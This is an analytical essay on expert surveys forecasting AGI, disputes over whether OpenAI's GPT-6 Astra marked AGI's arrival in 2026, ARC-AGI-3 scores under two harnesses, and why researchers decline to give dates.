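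The former employee's best guess is that the word "task" explains the difference in dates. People may take it to mean something narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation includes vague responsibilities. A machine might be able to draft any contract and research any case but fail to notice that the client needs a different kind of contract. This would explain why respondents expected machines to write a good research paper long before they could replace an AI researcher. It also fits the later performance of GPT-6.2 Astra, which can do extremely hard tasks when someone specifies them but didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

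The warm-up questions may have widened the gap. The LessWrong post suggests that both groups based their answers on the examples they had seen, and that the example tasks were easier than the example occupations. But in the 2022 questionnaire, the specific tasks came after the HLMI question, so only the occupations group had already seen examples, which included the respondents' own job. In 2016, North American respondents expected truck drivers' work to be automated in about 11 years and AI researchers' work in about 124. People know the difficult parts of their own work better than those of other people's work, so thinking about their own job first could easily make full automation seem further away.

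The third explanation, combined with some carelessness, therefore seems the most likely. It would mean that researchers can give meaningful dates for human-level AI, but that "AGI by 2047" and "AGI by 2116" can both be fair summaries of the same survey.

### How to find out

The simplest test would be to ask the same people both questions. Suppose someone answers that machines will be able to do every task by 2045 and every occupation by 2115, and an interviewer points out that an occupation seems to be a kind of task. If the respondent sees a mistake and changes one of the dates, the problem was carelessness. If they explain what an occupation requires beyond its tasks, the questions are different. If they can't say what a machine would have to do in either case, the critics who call the concept incoherent have a point.

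AI Impacts could also change one feature at a time. It could include the assumption about disruption in the occupations question, or ask about full automation before the specific jobs instead of after. Any change that brought the dates closer together would explain at least part of the gap. Existing responses might help without a new survey, because the 2022 form had an optional box for comments on "your interpretation of this question".

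### Forecasts since 2023

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest, because respondents gave them seven months after the release of GPT-4 and other forecasts have changed a lot since then. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the median date for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In the newer survey that Epoch AI described, the date for HLMI was 2030. These forecasts come from different people using different definitions, so progress in AI can't account for all of the changes. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by returning to the same panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute asked its panelists about AGI timelines again about a year after it first surveyed them.

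AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on methods said the results were "coming soon", but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The new date for full automation may be more interesting than the new date for HLMI. If HLMI has moved into the 2030s and full automation is still in the next century, it will be hard to keep treating the two terms as describing the same event.

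## Whether anyone could tell that AGI had arrived

A forecaster who has chosen a definition of AGI still needs a way to tell whether the forecast came true, which is harder for AGI than for an event like a solar eclipse. When two of the best-known executives in technology said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, experts disputed the claim within days.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). His plainest statement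 was "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, 2026). But he also left readers to decide whether Astra qualified (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

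Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A pollster could check that claim, but it is more about people's opinions than about Astra. He also said that OpenAI had started out expecting a moment that everyone would recognize. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he told reporters that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in 2025 that there would be no clear signal, although they attach much less importance to AGI than Brockman does. A month before the launch, in the conversation *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), OpenAI's chief futurist suggested that society might already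 have crossed the threshold without fully noticing.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on social media a few days after the launch that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such announcement of the year, and that in the first he cited the popularity of AI agents. If AGI had already arrived then, it couldn't arrive again with Astra, so he seems to have changed his standard. Between the two announcements he told investors that AGI had already been achieved "for many tasks", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. That is an odd thing to say about general intelligence, because narrow machines also beat people at many tasks. Huang has an obvious interest in the matter. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more are on the way,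 according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

### The AGI Society's comparison

Neither man had named a test, so the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. The society began by conceding that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

The first row of its table is Alan Turing's imitation game from 1950, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. The second is the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The Society has evidence on both tests only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra.

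The imitation game is the more revealing of the two. Turing proposed it as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In Brockman's interview with Stratechery, the interviewer remarked that machines had obviously learned to talk like people long ago. Yet hardly anyone says AGI arrived then. This is fairly good evidence for the skeptics, because the test had a definite outcome and people stopped treating it as authoritative once machines could pass it.

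Choosing a test means choosing a definition of AGI, because other tests on the Society's list require very different things. The robot student test requires a machine to take university classes and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people do for pay. In the old coffee test, a machine must make coffee in a stranger's house. A model without a body fails that test however clever it is, though Morris and colleagues would say that AGI doesn't need a body.

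The employment test is closest to OpenAI's own definition, which concerns "most economically valuable work". OpenAI has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic points out that the launch materials gave no GDPval score for Astra. There may be a mundane reason for the omission, but a score would have been the most direct evidence OpenAI could have offered that Astra met the company's definition.

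OpenAI did publish many other scores. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software. These scores are impressive, but neither benchmark has a threshold at which a system counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* sets such a threshold for its ten-domain score, and the test by Marcus and Brundage also has one.

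The Society also asks which machine people are judging. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then put it into a form a computer could check. The Society warns against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's models can do together. Their combined abilities might count towards whether OpenAI has AGI, but not towards whether Astra is AGI.

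### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

People most often cited GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and then plan. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports a second score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the same games.

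The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, which uses features built by OpenAI, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
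|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

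Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. OpenAI objected to it in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because an earlier model did far better when it could keep its reasoning. The objection is reasonable, since the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking. But having two harnesses makes it easy to compare models incorrectly. Many reports, including The Next Web's by its own admission, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

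Suppose two people had bet in July on whether an AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by mid-September. They would have named a test, a score and a date, which is much more than Brockman or Huang did, but they could still have argued over who had won.

The human standard is also unclear. ARC Prize says humans can solve every one of the games, but TechRepublic reports that the average human tester scored 48%. If that figure is comparable, Astra beat the average person even in the standard harness, but not the best people. ARC Prize also found that on 96% of levels, Astra with OpenAI's features needed fewer actions than the median among people who completed the level. The foundation had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient than machines in this way.

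Even so, ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It does think that an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, so it treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. In September, Astra hadn't fully passed.

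The test was useful for only a short time. In July the best score on ARC Prize's *Results* page was 30%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia had reached 100% with Claude Opus 5 by adding elaborate memory and tools. If a perfect score meant AGI, Nvidia's version of this older model would arguably have reached it before Astra.

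### Who disputed the claims

Toby Walsh, who ran a 2017 forecasting survey, doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In December 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said OpenAI's o3 model was not AGI because it still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks (Fortune, 2024).

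Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser what they thought was still missing. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less text than the whole internet. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no stable definition or measurement to judge it by. OpenAI also describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that tools and memory can change a result by 37 percentage points. But if she is right, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument counts against announcing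 any verdict.

Walsh said there would probably never be a single test for AGI, but his own position shows that a strict definition can still be partly checked. If AGI must match people at every cognitive task, one failure shows that it hasn't arrived, but no number of successes can show that it has, because there might always be another task that nobody has tried. People would become more confident gradually, as they searched for tasks that children could do and machines couldn't and found fewer and fewer, so it would be hard to name a date even if everyone accepted the definition.

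### The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI

Until Microsoft and OpenAI took AGI out of their deal in April 2026, they needed a way to tell whether it existed. Originally, OpenAI's board alone would decide. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

The panel was a sensible idea. Courts also handle vague terms by appointing someone to decide. A jury can reach a verdict on a particular day about whether a driver was negligent, even though there is no formula for exactly how careless a negligent driver has to be. A panel could have given AGI an official arrival date without an agreed definition, although another group of equally qualified people might have voted differently.

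This procedure had been gone for about four months when Brockman made his announcement, so the announcement carried little risk. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have stripped Microsoft of valuable rights, and its lawyers would have examined it closely. In September 2026, OpenAI's president could welcome everyone to the AGI era even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reports.

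### Whether scientists will agree by 2040

In the fall of 2023, Elon University's research center Imagining the Digital Future asked experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 who answered its questions about AGI, 45% thought this at least somewhat likely, 49% thought it at least somewhat unlikely, and 6% said they didn't know.

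It is tempting to read this as an even split over whether AGI will arrive by 2040, but the question also asks whether scientists will agree about it. If consensus comes only after AGI does, then

$$P(\text{consensus by 2040})=P(\text{AGI by 2040})\times P(\text{consensus by 2040}\mid\text{AGI by 2040}).$$

Someone who is 80% sure that AGI will arrive by 2040, but sees only a 50% chance that scientists would then agree it had, puts the chance of both at 40% and answers "somewhat unlikely". Someone who sees a 42% chance that AGI will arrive by then, and is 95% sure that scientists would agree, gives the same answer. The center did not ask for written explanations, which might have shown whether a respondent mainly doubted that AGI would arrive or that scientists would agree it had.

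The "likely" answers are easier to interpret, because the people who gave them must have thought both that AGI would probably arrive and that scientists would probably recognize it. So in 2023 at least 45% of these respondents didn't think the concept was too confused for scientists to agree on. The events of September 2026 should make them a little less confident, though scientists still have 14 years to agree.

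### An empty concept or a blurred border

The September dispute could mean that "AGI" is an empty term that executives can apply to any product. It could also mean that the term is meaningful but vague and Astra is a borderline case, as Irving's comparison with the Bay Area would suggest.

If the concept of AGI were empty, people's verdicts on whether it had arrived shouldn't depend much on what machines can do. Huang's announcements fit this description quite well, and so does a "spiritual concept" that readers may apply as they see fit. The critics' verdicts don't, because Walsh, Chollet, Bach and Goertzel each named something that the machine couldn't do or did badly. Most of these failings can be investigated. For example, someone could test Astra on tasks that eight-year-olds find trivial. Nearly all of these critics would probably also accept that a machine was AGI if it learned as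 efficiently as a person, had original ideas and failed at nothing a child could do.

The blurred border is therefore the better explanation of the researchers' dispute, but not a complete one. Bach wants a machine that learns from very little, while Brockman told Stratechery that how a system remembers is a detail as long as it can learn from and adapt to its users. Johnson objects to using economic value as the threshold at all. These people want different things from AI, which makes the concept contested as well as vague.

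Astronomers had a similar problem with the word "planet". In 2005 the discoverers of Eris, a body about the size of Pluto, announced it as the tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Someone who had bet in 2000 that astronomers would find a tenth planet within a decade would have seemed to win in 2005 and lose a year later, although Eris hadn't changed. The word "planet" was still meaningful, and nobody doubted that Jupiter was one. But the bet needed either a definition in advance or an authority to settle it afterward.

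No official body decides whether AGI has arrived, so forecasters have to rely on conditions written in advance, as forecasting platforms do. Someone who predicted in 2020 that "AGI" would arrive by the end of 2026, without specifying any conditions, has no way to find out whether they were right.

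## How many researchers decline, and for what reasons

Nobody knows how many researchers decline to forecast AGI because they doubt the concept, though many might reasonably do so, since experts can't agree on whether AGI has already arrived. To find out, a pollster would have to ask researchers for a date, count the ones who don't give one and ask them why. No large survey seems to have done all three. Michael and colleagues counted objections to statements about AGI but didn't ask for dates. Grace and colleagues did ask for dates, but respondents could skip the question without saying why. Most of the other evidence comes from interviews and from surveys on related subjects. It suggests that only a small minority of the researchers who talk to pollsters reject the concept outright, but there is little of it, and it covers almost nobody who ignores pollsters.

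### Objections to the question

The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues is the most direct evidence, because respondents could answer "question is ill-posed". They worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The published results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, or about 5% of the 6,323 who had done so. They responded to 32 statements, of which four concerned AGI and major risks:

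| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Understanding the possible development of AGI, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

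The percentages exclude anyone who called the statement ill-posed, felt too poorly informed to answer or preferred not to say. These three answers together made up less than 20% of responses to each statement, so at most 65 of the 327 respondents can have called any one AGI statement ill-posed.

The true number is probably much smaller. The three answers together made up less than 10% of responses for three-quarters of the statements, so they reached 10% for only about eight. The most common of the three was "insufficiently informed", which many respondents chose for two statements about a collapse in the field's funding and four about whether particular kinds of research were on the wrong track. If those six are among the eight, at most two of the four statements on AGI and major risks can have reached 10%.

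The statements about whether language models could understand language are a useful comparison, because Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, as they did "AGI". Many respondents complained in the comments that this made the statements harder to answer, but only 3–5% (roughly 10 to 16 people) called them ill-posed. Evidently, many researchers will respond to a statement even when they object that a key term is undefined.

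Even so, the ill-posed box probably missed some people who reject the concept of AGI. The form had no neutral option, and respondents were told to pick a side if they leaned toward it even slightly. Someone who thinks AGI is nonsense could also sincerely disagree that recent models are steps toward it, because they think nothing could be. This could in principle explain all of the 43% who disagreed, but respondents who doubted that a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to disagree (a correlation of 0.42), which suggests that many of them doubted the models rather than the concept.

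The 57% who agreed are easier to interpret, since someone who believes models are approaching AGI is unlikely to believe there is no such thing. Even if 20% of respondents had chosen one of the other answers, those who agreed would still be about 46% of everyone who responded to the statement. So nearly half of these researchers, if not more, thought AGI was clear enough to tell whether the field was moving toward it.

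In the 2022 survey, 23% of respondents thought AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did but disagreed that AGI should be a priority. Researchers like these might skip a question about AGI but still estimate when most office work will be automated.

The respondents may not represent their field, since 58% lived in the United States and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. But AGI was only one of six subjects, so people who dislike the topic had less reason to skip this survey than one about AGI timelines. The bigger limitation is that the survey "didn't target AGI timelines", as one of its organizers writes in *Survey of NLP Researchers*. A researcher may find the concept of AGI clear enough to make it a priority but too unclear to forecast when it will arrive.

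### Agreement about "intelligence"

Some critics of AGI, such as Gopnik, object to the word "intelligence" as much as to "general". In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers to test whether they agree on what "intelligence" means. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 people in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields completed the survey. Respondents chose the criteria relevant to their own use of the word from a list that included reasoning and having a body.

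About 86% chose generalization, described on the form as handling new types of data and situations. About 83% chose adaptability, and 83% chose reasoning. The choices hardly differed between fields, occupations or career stages. This is good evidence that researchers share at least some of what they mean by "intelligence".

It doesn't show that they share a definition, because respondents could choose as many criteria as they liked and didn't have to say how much of each was enough. People can agree that a good apartment is cheap, quiet and close to work and still disagree about every apartment they visit. When Højer and colleagues asked whether current language models were intelligent, about 56% of the students said yes, compared with about 23% of the senior researchers, even though the two groups had chosen nearly the same criteria. Overall, fewer respondents considered the models intelligent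 than considered ants intelligent, and 62% thought no adequate test of intelligence existed. The models have improved greatly since then, so the verdicts may have changed. But the pattern is what one would expect if "intelligence" is vague, with a shared core and an unclear border, rather than incoherent.

Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them left after the questions about their background, just before the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues suggest that even researchers who volunteer for such a survey may find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence". If all 86 left for that reason, the difficulty stopped 22% of everyone who started. But people abandon online forms for many reasons, and entering a job title takes much less effort than choosing from a list of abstract criteria. A fairer test would compare this dropout rate with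 the rate at the same point in a survey on an easier subject.

Some respondents clearly rejected the concept of intelligence in their comments. One wrote that it originated in eugenics and racism, and that ranking people by it was abhorrent. The form had no "none of these" option, so this person chose some criteria "but under duress", and the results count them as someone who has criteria for intelligence. A few others wrote that intelligence wasn't a useful concept for assessing either people or machines. These were only a handful of the 303 respondents, but all of them finished the survey, so a completed form doesn't prove that the respondent accepts the concept. Some of the people who have given pollsters a date for AGI may have felt the same way.

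Only 16.2% of respondents said that creating intelligent technology was one of their research goals, compared with 72.5% who wanted to add to scientific knowledge. Højer and colleagues think the 16.2% may be too high, since people interested in intelligence were more likely to respond. Most AI researchers polled about AGI may therefore be answering about something they aren't trying to build.

### Dates given in interviews

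Unlike pollsters, interviewers can notice a refusal and ask about it. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Demis Hassabis and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. According to The Verge (2018), five of the 23 didn't name a year.

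The five are 22% of the group, which may be the highest documented refusal rate among people an interviewer asked directly for a date. But if two of them had answered, the rate would have been 13%. The Verge doesn't report why any of the five declined. It does report that interviewees stressed how hard it is to predict progress in AI. Some thought the field was missing fundamental breakthroughs, while others thought it had most of the tools it needed. Both groups were arguing about how to reach AGI, so they seem to have accepted the concept.

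Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed a larger and less famous group in early 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. At some point in the conversation, 75% (about 73 people) said that humanity would eventually develop AGI, a label the project calls imprecise. Another 22% (about 21 people) thought it never would, which leaves about three people in neither group.

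Of those who expected AGI eventually, 32% thought it would take up to 50 years, 40% thought 50 to 200 years, and 18% thought longer, while 28% were very uncertain and gave a wide range. (The figures total more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer.) The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so these dates are now little use as forecasts, but they show that people were willing to give them. One interviewee said that AGI was too far away to estimate well but offered "50 plus years" in the same answer, then didn't know whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand.

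People who answered "never" most often explained that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress in AI, though some may have meant that the concept is nonsense. The more common reason is a judgment about the technology, and new technology could change it. Of the 30 people who told Gates at some point that AGI would not happen, nine soon changed their minds and estimated when it might. They would be unlikely to do that if they believed the concept was incoherent.

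An interview can also make people more willing to answer, since it is awkward to keep refusing a friendly stranger. Gates writes that few people responded to the invitations and that those who did were probably friendlier than average. So the true rate of refusal among AI researchers may well be higher than three in 97. But if doubts about the concept were widespread, more of them should have come up in 97 conversations about the future of AI.

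### Five reasons for declining

Researchers decline to predict when AGI will arrive for at least five reasons, and those who answer "I don't know" could have any of them in mind. A pollster could distinguish these reasons by changing the question or the conditions and seeing who then answers.

| Why the researcher declines | What might produce an answer |
|---|---|
| The concept of AGI is confused | A list of exact tests in place of the term |
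| Nobody can predict research breakthroughs | Permission to give a very wide range |
| The researcher lacks the expertise | A question about the researcher's own specialty |
| A wrong date could harm the researcher's reputation | Anonymity |
| The survey seems biased | A pollster the researcher trusts |

Researchers who reject the concept have explained their position in far more detail than the others, but few have clearly refused to give a date because of it. In 2025 and 2026, critics such as Khlaaf, Moskvichev and Johnson objected to the concept while discussing definitions or companies' announcements. They might refuse to date "AGI" but still be willing to predict when a machine will pass the ten-domain test. Recht perhaps comes closest to declining, but he called the question unimportant rather than meaningless. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists but expects machines to match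 people in every domain.

Kapoor and Narayanan refused to forecast the arrival of "strong AGI" beyond 2029, but they had already agreed on a definition of it, so the definition can't have been the main obstacle.

Judging from the surveys and interviews, perhaps one in ten researchers who respond to pollsters, and possibly far fewer, would refuse to give a date because they reject the concept of AGI. This is a guess based on small, unrepresentative groups. Most researchers could still think AGI is badly defined, since the NLP researchers who complained about the word "understand" mostly answered anyway.

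### Doubting the route or the destination

A much larger share of researchers doubt that current methods will produce AGI, and readers can easily mistake them for people who doubt the concept. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. In Højer and colleagues' survey, about 60% of respondents disagreed that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent.

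A researcher can doubt that language models will lead to AGI without doubting the concept of AGI. Someone who thinks that AGI requires good long-term memory, and that larger language models will never have it, must have some idea of what AGI is. Such a researcher has a reason to give a later date, or to make the date depend on a new method, but not to refuse to give one. LeCun and Hassabis, for example, both expect machines to reach human-level intelligence by some route other than language models.

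The AAAI survey asked how likely scaling was to produce AGI, so the simplest explanation for most of the doubtful answers is that respondents doubted the method. The result isn't evidence that three-quarters of researchers consider AGI meaningless. Some of the doubters may still reject the concept, since a person who thinks AGI is nonsense would also call scaling unlikely to produce it.

### Unpredictable breakthroughs

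The belief that nobody can predict breakthroughs has better support as a reason for declining, because well-known researchers have given it themselves. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told Ford that a numerical prediction about AGI felt "quite futile". He told the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said on September 11, 1933 that people would never be able to extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about the speech, was annoyed by it, and came up with the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. (The Verge doesn't say whether Russell was one of the five who gave Ford no date.)

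The story also shows that an unpredictable event can have a clear definition. Rutherford and Szilard both knew what it would mean to extract energy from atoms but disagreed about whether it was possible, so a more careful definition wouldn't have helped Rutherford predict it.

In a World Economic Forum article (2018), Irakli Beridze, who ran a United Nations center for AI and robotics, says that nobody can claim with any authority that AGI will arrive within a certain time, or at all. In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also stresses how much researchers still don't understand, but says that AGI may be possible within 50 years.

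So uncertainty leads some people to refuse and others to give a vague answer, and the second response seems more reasonable. Someone who finds breakthroughs unpredictable can say that there is a 10% chance of AGI within five years and a 10% chance that it will take more than two centuries. A person who really had no idea when it would arrive would be as willing to bet on next Tuesday as on the whole of the next century, and hardly anyone is. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast, for example, says "we don't know" when transformative AI will arrive, but gives a median of 2038 and adds that he can't rule out its arrival within nine months. (By "transformative AI" he means a system capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the speed of scientific progress.)

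Russell could reply that such numbers look more precise than they are, and that readers will remember 2038 and forget the rest. That is a fair objection to publishing a median without a range. It also gives careful people a reason to decline in an interview, where a journalist may print only one number, but less reason to decline in a survey that collects several probabilities.

### Expertise and reputation

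Researchers may also decline because they feel unqualified. The NLP survey provides some indirect evidence, since "insufficiently informed" was the most common of the three answers that didn't take a side. Respondents chose it most for statements about future funding and about particular areas of research, which few people follow closely outside their own specialty. An AI researcher who is an expert on translation software may know very little about robotics, energy supplies or long-term memory, all of which could affect when AGI arrives.

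But a lack of expertise doesn't seem to stop many people from answering. Most respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave dates, though few had thought extensively about the subject. Those who do decline for this reason may be the most careful researchers, because they recognize how little they know about it.

The best evidence that researchers worry about their reputations also comes from Ford. Of the 18 people who gave him a year, 16 did so only on condition that he not attach their names to it. The other two gave the earliest and latest years in the group: Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, said 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, said 2200. Ford told The Verge that people who gave early dates were probably worried "about being held to it", though he thought the difficulty of prediction also made people reluctant. If he had insisted on names, he might have reported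 that 21 of the 23 declined, and readers could easily have concluded that nearly all leading researchers considered the concept of AGI too confused to forecast.

Counts of public refusals may include researchers who have given a date in an anonymous survey. Because those surveys are anonymous, concern for reputation explains little of why some researchers don't give a date in them, although some may not trust pollsters to keep their answers private.

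### Distrust of the survey

Some researchers object to the people asking the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which runs the survey led by Katja Grace, has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its backers have paid for campaigns about the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Some researchers suspect that the funding has influenced how the survey asks about that danger. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about it, and that at least one survey should ask.

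These critics object to the questions about extinction. We can infer little from that about whether they would forecast AGI's arrival in someone else's survey, but it does give them a reason to decline the next invitation. Hubert Dreyfus is one of the few people who put such a reason in writing, complaining of bias when he refused to take part in an earlier poll.

Distrust is hard to measure because the people who feel it most strongly don't fill in surveys. Gates's invitations gave researchers little to object to. They offered payment, didn't mention AI safety and introduced the project with general questions about the benefits and risks of AI, yet Gates describes the response rate as "generally very low". Most of the researchers who ignored these emails are very unlikely to have been protesting against the concept of AGI. They were probably busy, or don't answer strangers. When a survey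 does mention AGI, some people presumably decline because of it, but an outside observer can't distinguish them from people who were too busy to reply.

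## What missing answers do to a combined forecast

If researchers skip a survey because they are busy, and their views are as mixed as everyone else's, their absence only makes the combined forecast slightly less precise. If they skip it because of their views, the forecast suffers from nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. People who reject the concept of AGI are an unusual case because they may not have a date in mind at all.

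Müller and Bostrom worried about this when they ran their 2012–2013 poll, and they published enough detail for readers to work out how much it could matter.

### Who answered the 2012–2013 poll

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when HLMI would exist. They defined HLMI as a machine that equals or outperforms a typical person in most professions.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean year for a 50% chance |
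|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 2073 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 2092 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 2072 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 2097 |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 2081 |

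Müller and Bostrom feared that people who thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less likely to reply. This is partly why they coined the term HLMI and kept "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" out of the questionnaire. In their letter to the most-cited authors, they asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which gave anyone who disliked talk of superintelligence a reason to refuse before opening the form.

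Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom call his reply characteristic but quote no others.

The response rates are an unreliable measure of belief in AGI, although people who attend AGI conferences answered most often. The Greek association's members received their invitation through a mailing list, and most of them had probably never heard of the pollsters. The two conference groups are easier to compare because both knew who was asking. The Thessaloniki group included more critics of bold claims about AI, and its response rate was 16 percentage points lower than the Oxford group's. But this gap may have little to do with the critics, because the pollsters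 wrote to the Oxford group about ten days after its conference and to the Thessaloniki group more than a year after. In addition, about 15 of the people on the Thessaloniki list had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and a number of them did not respond. If none of those 15 replied, the response rate among the rest was 59%, which would account for most of the gap.

### Three answers from 28 people

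Müller and Bostrom also tried to find out what the people who had not responded thought. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and got responses from three after pressing all 28 by personal email.

The two highly cited authors' average year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2025, 25 years earlier than their group's median. The third person gave a year later than the Thessaloniki median. The published comparison with that group's mean implies 2083 and the comparison with its median implies 2103, so one of them is probably a misprint. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected HLMI later, though they admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

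A sample of three is too small even if the three were typical. Suppose 40% of the silent people considered the question senseless. Three people picked at random from that group would include no one with that view about 22% of the time, since 0.6³ is about 0.22.

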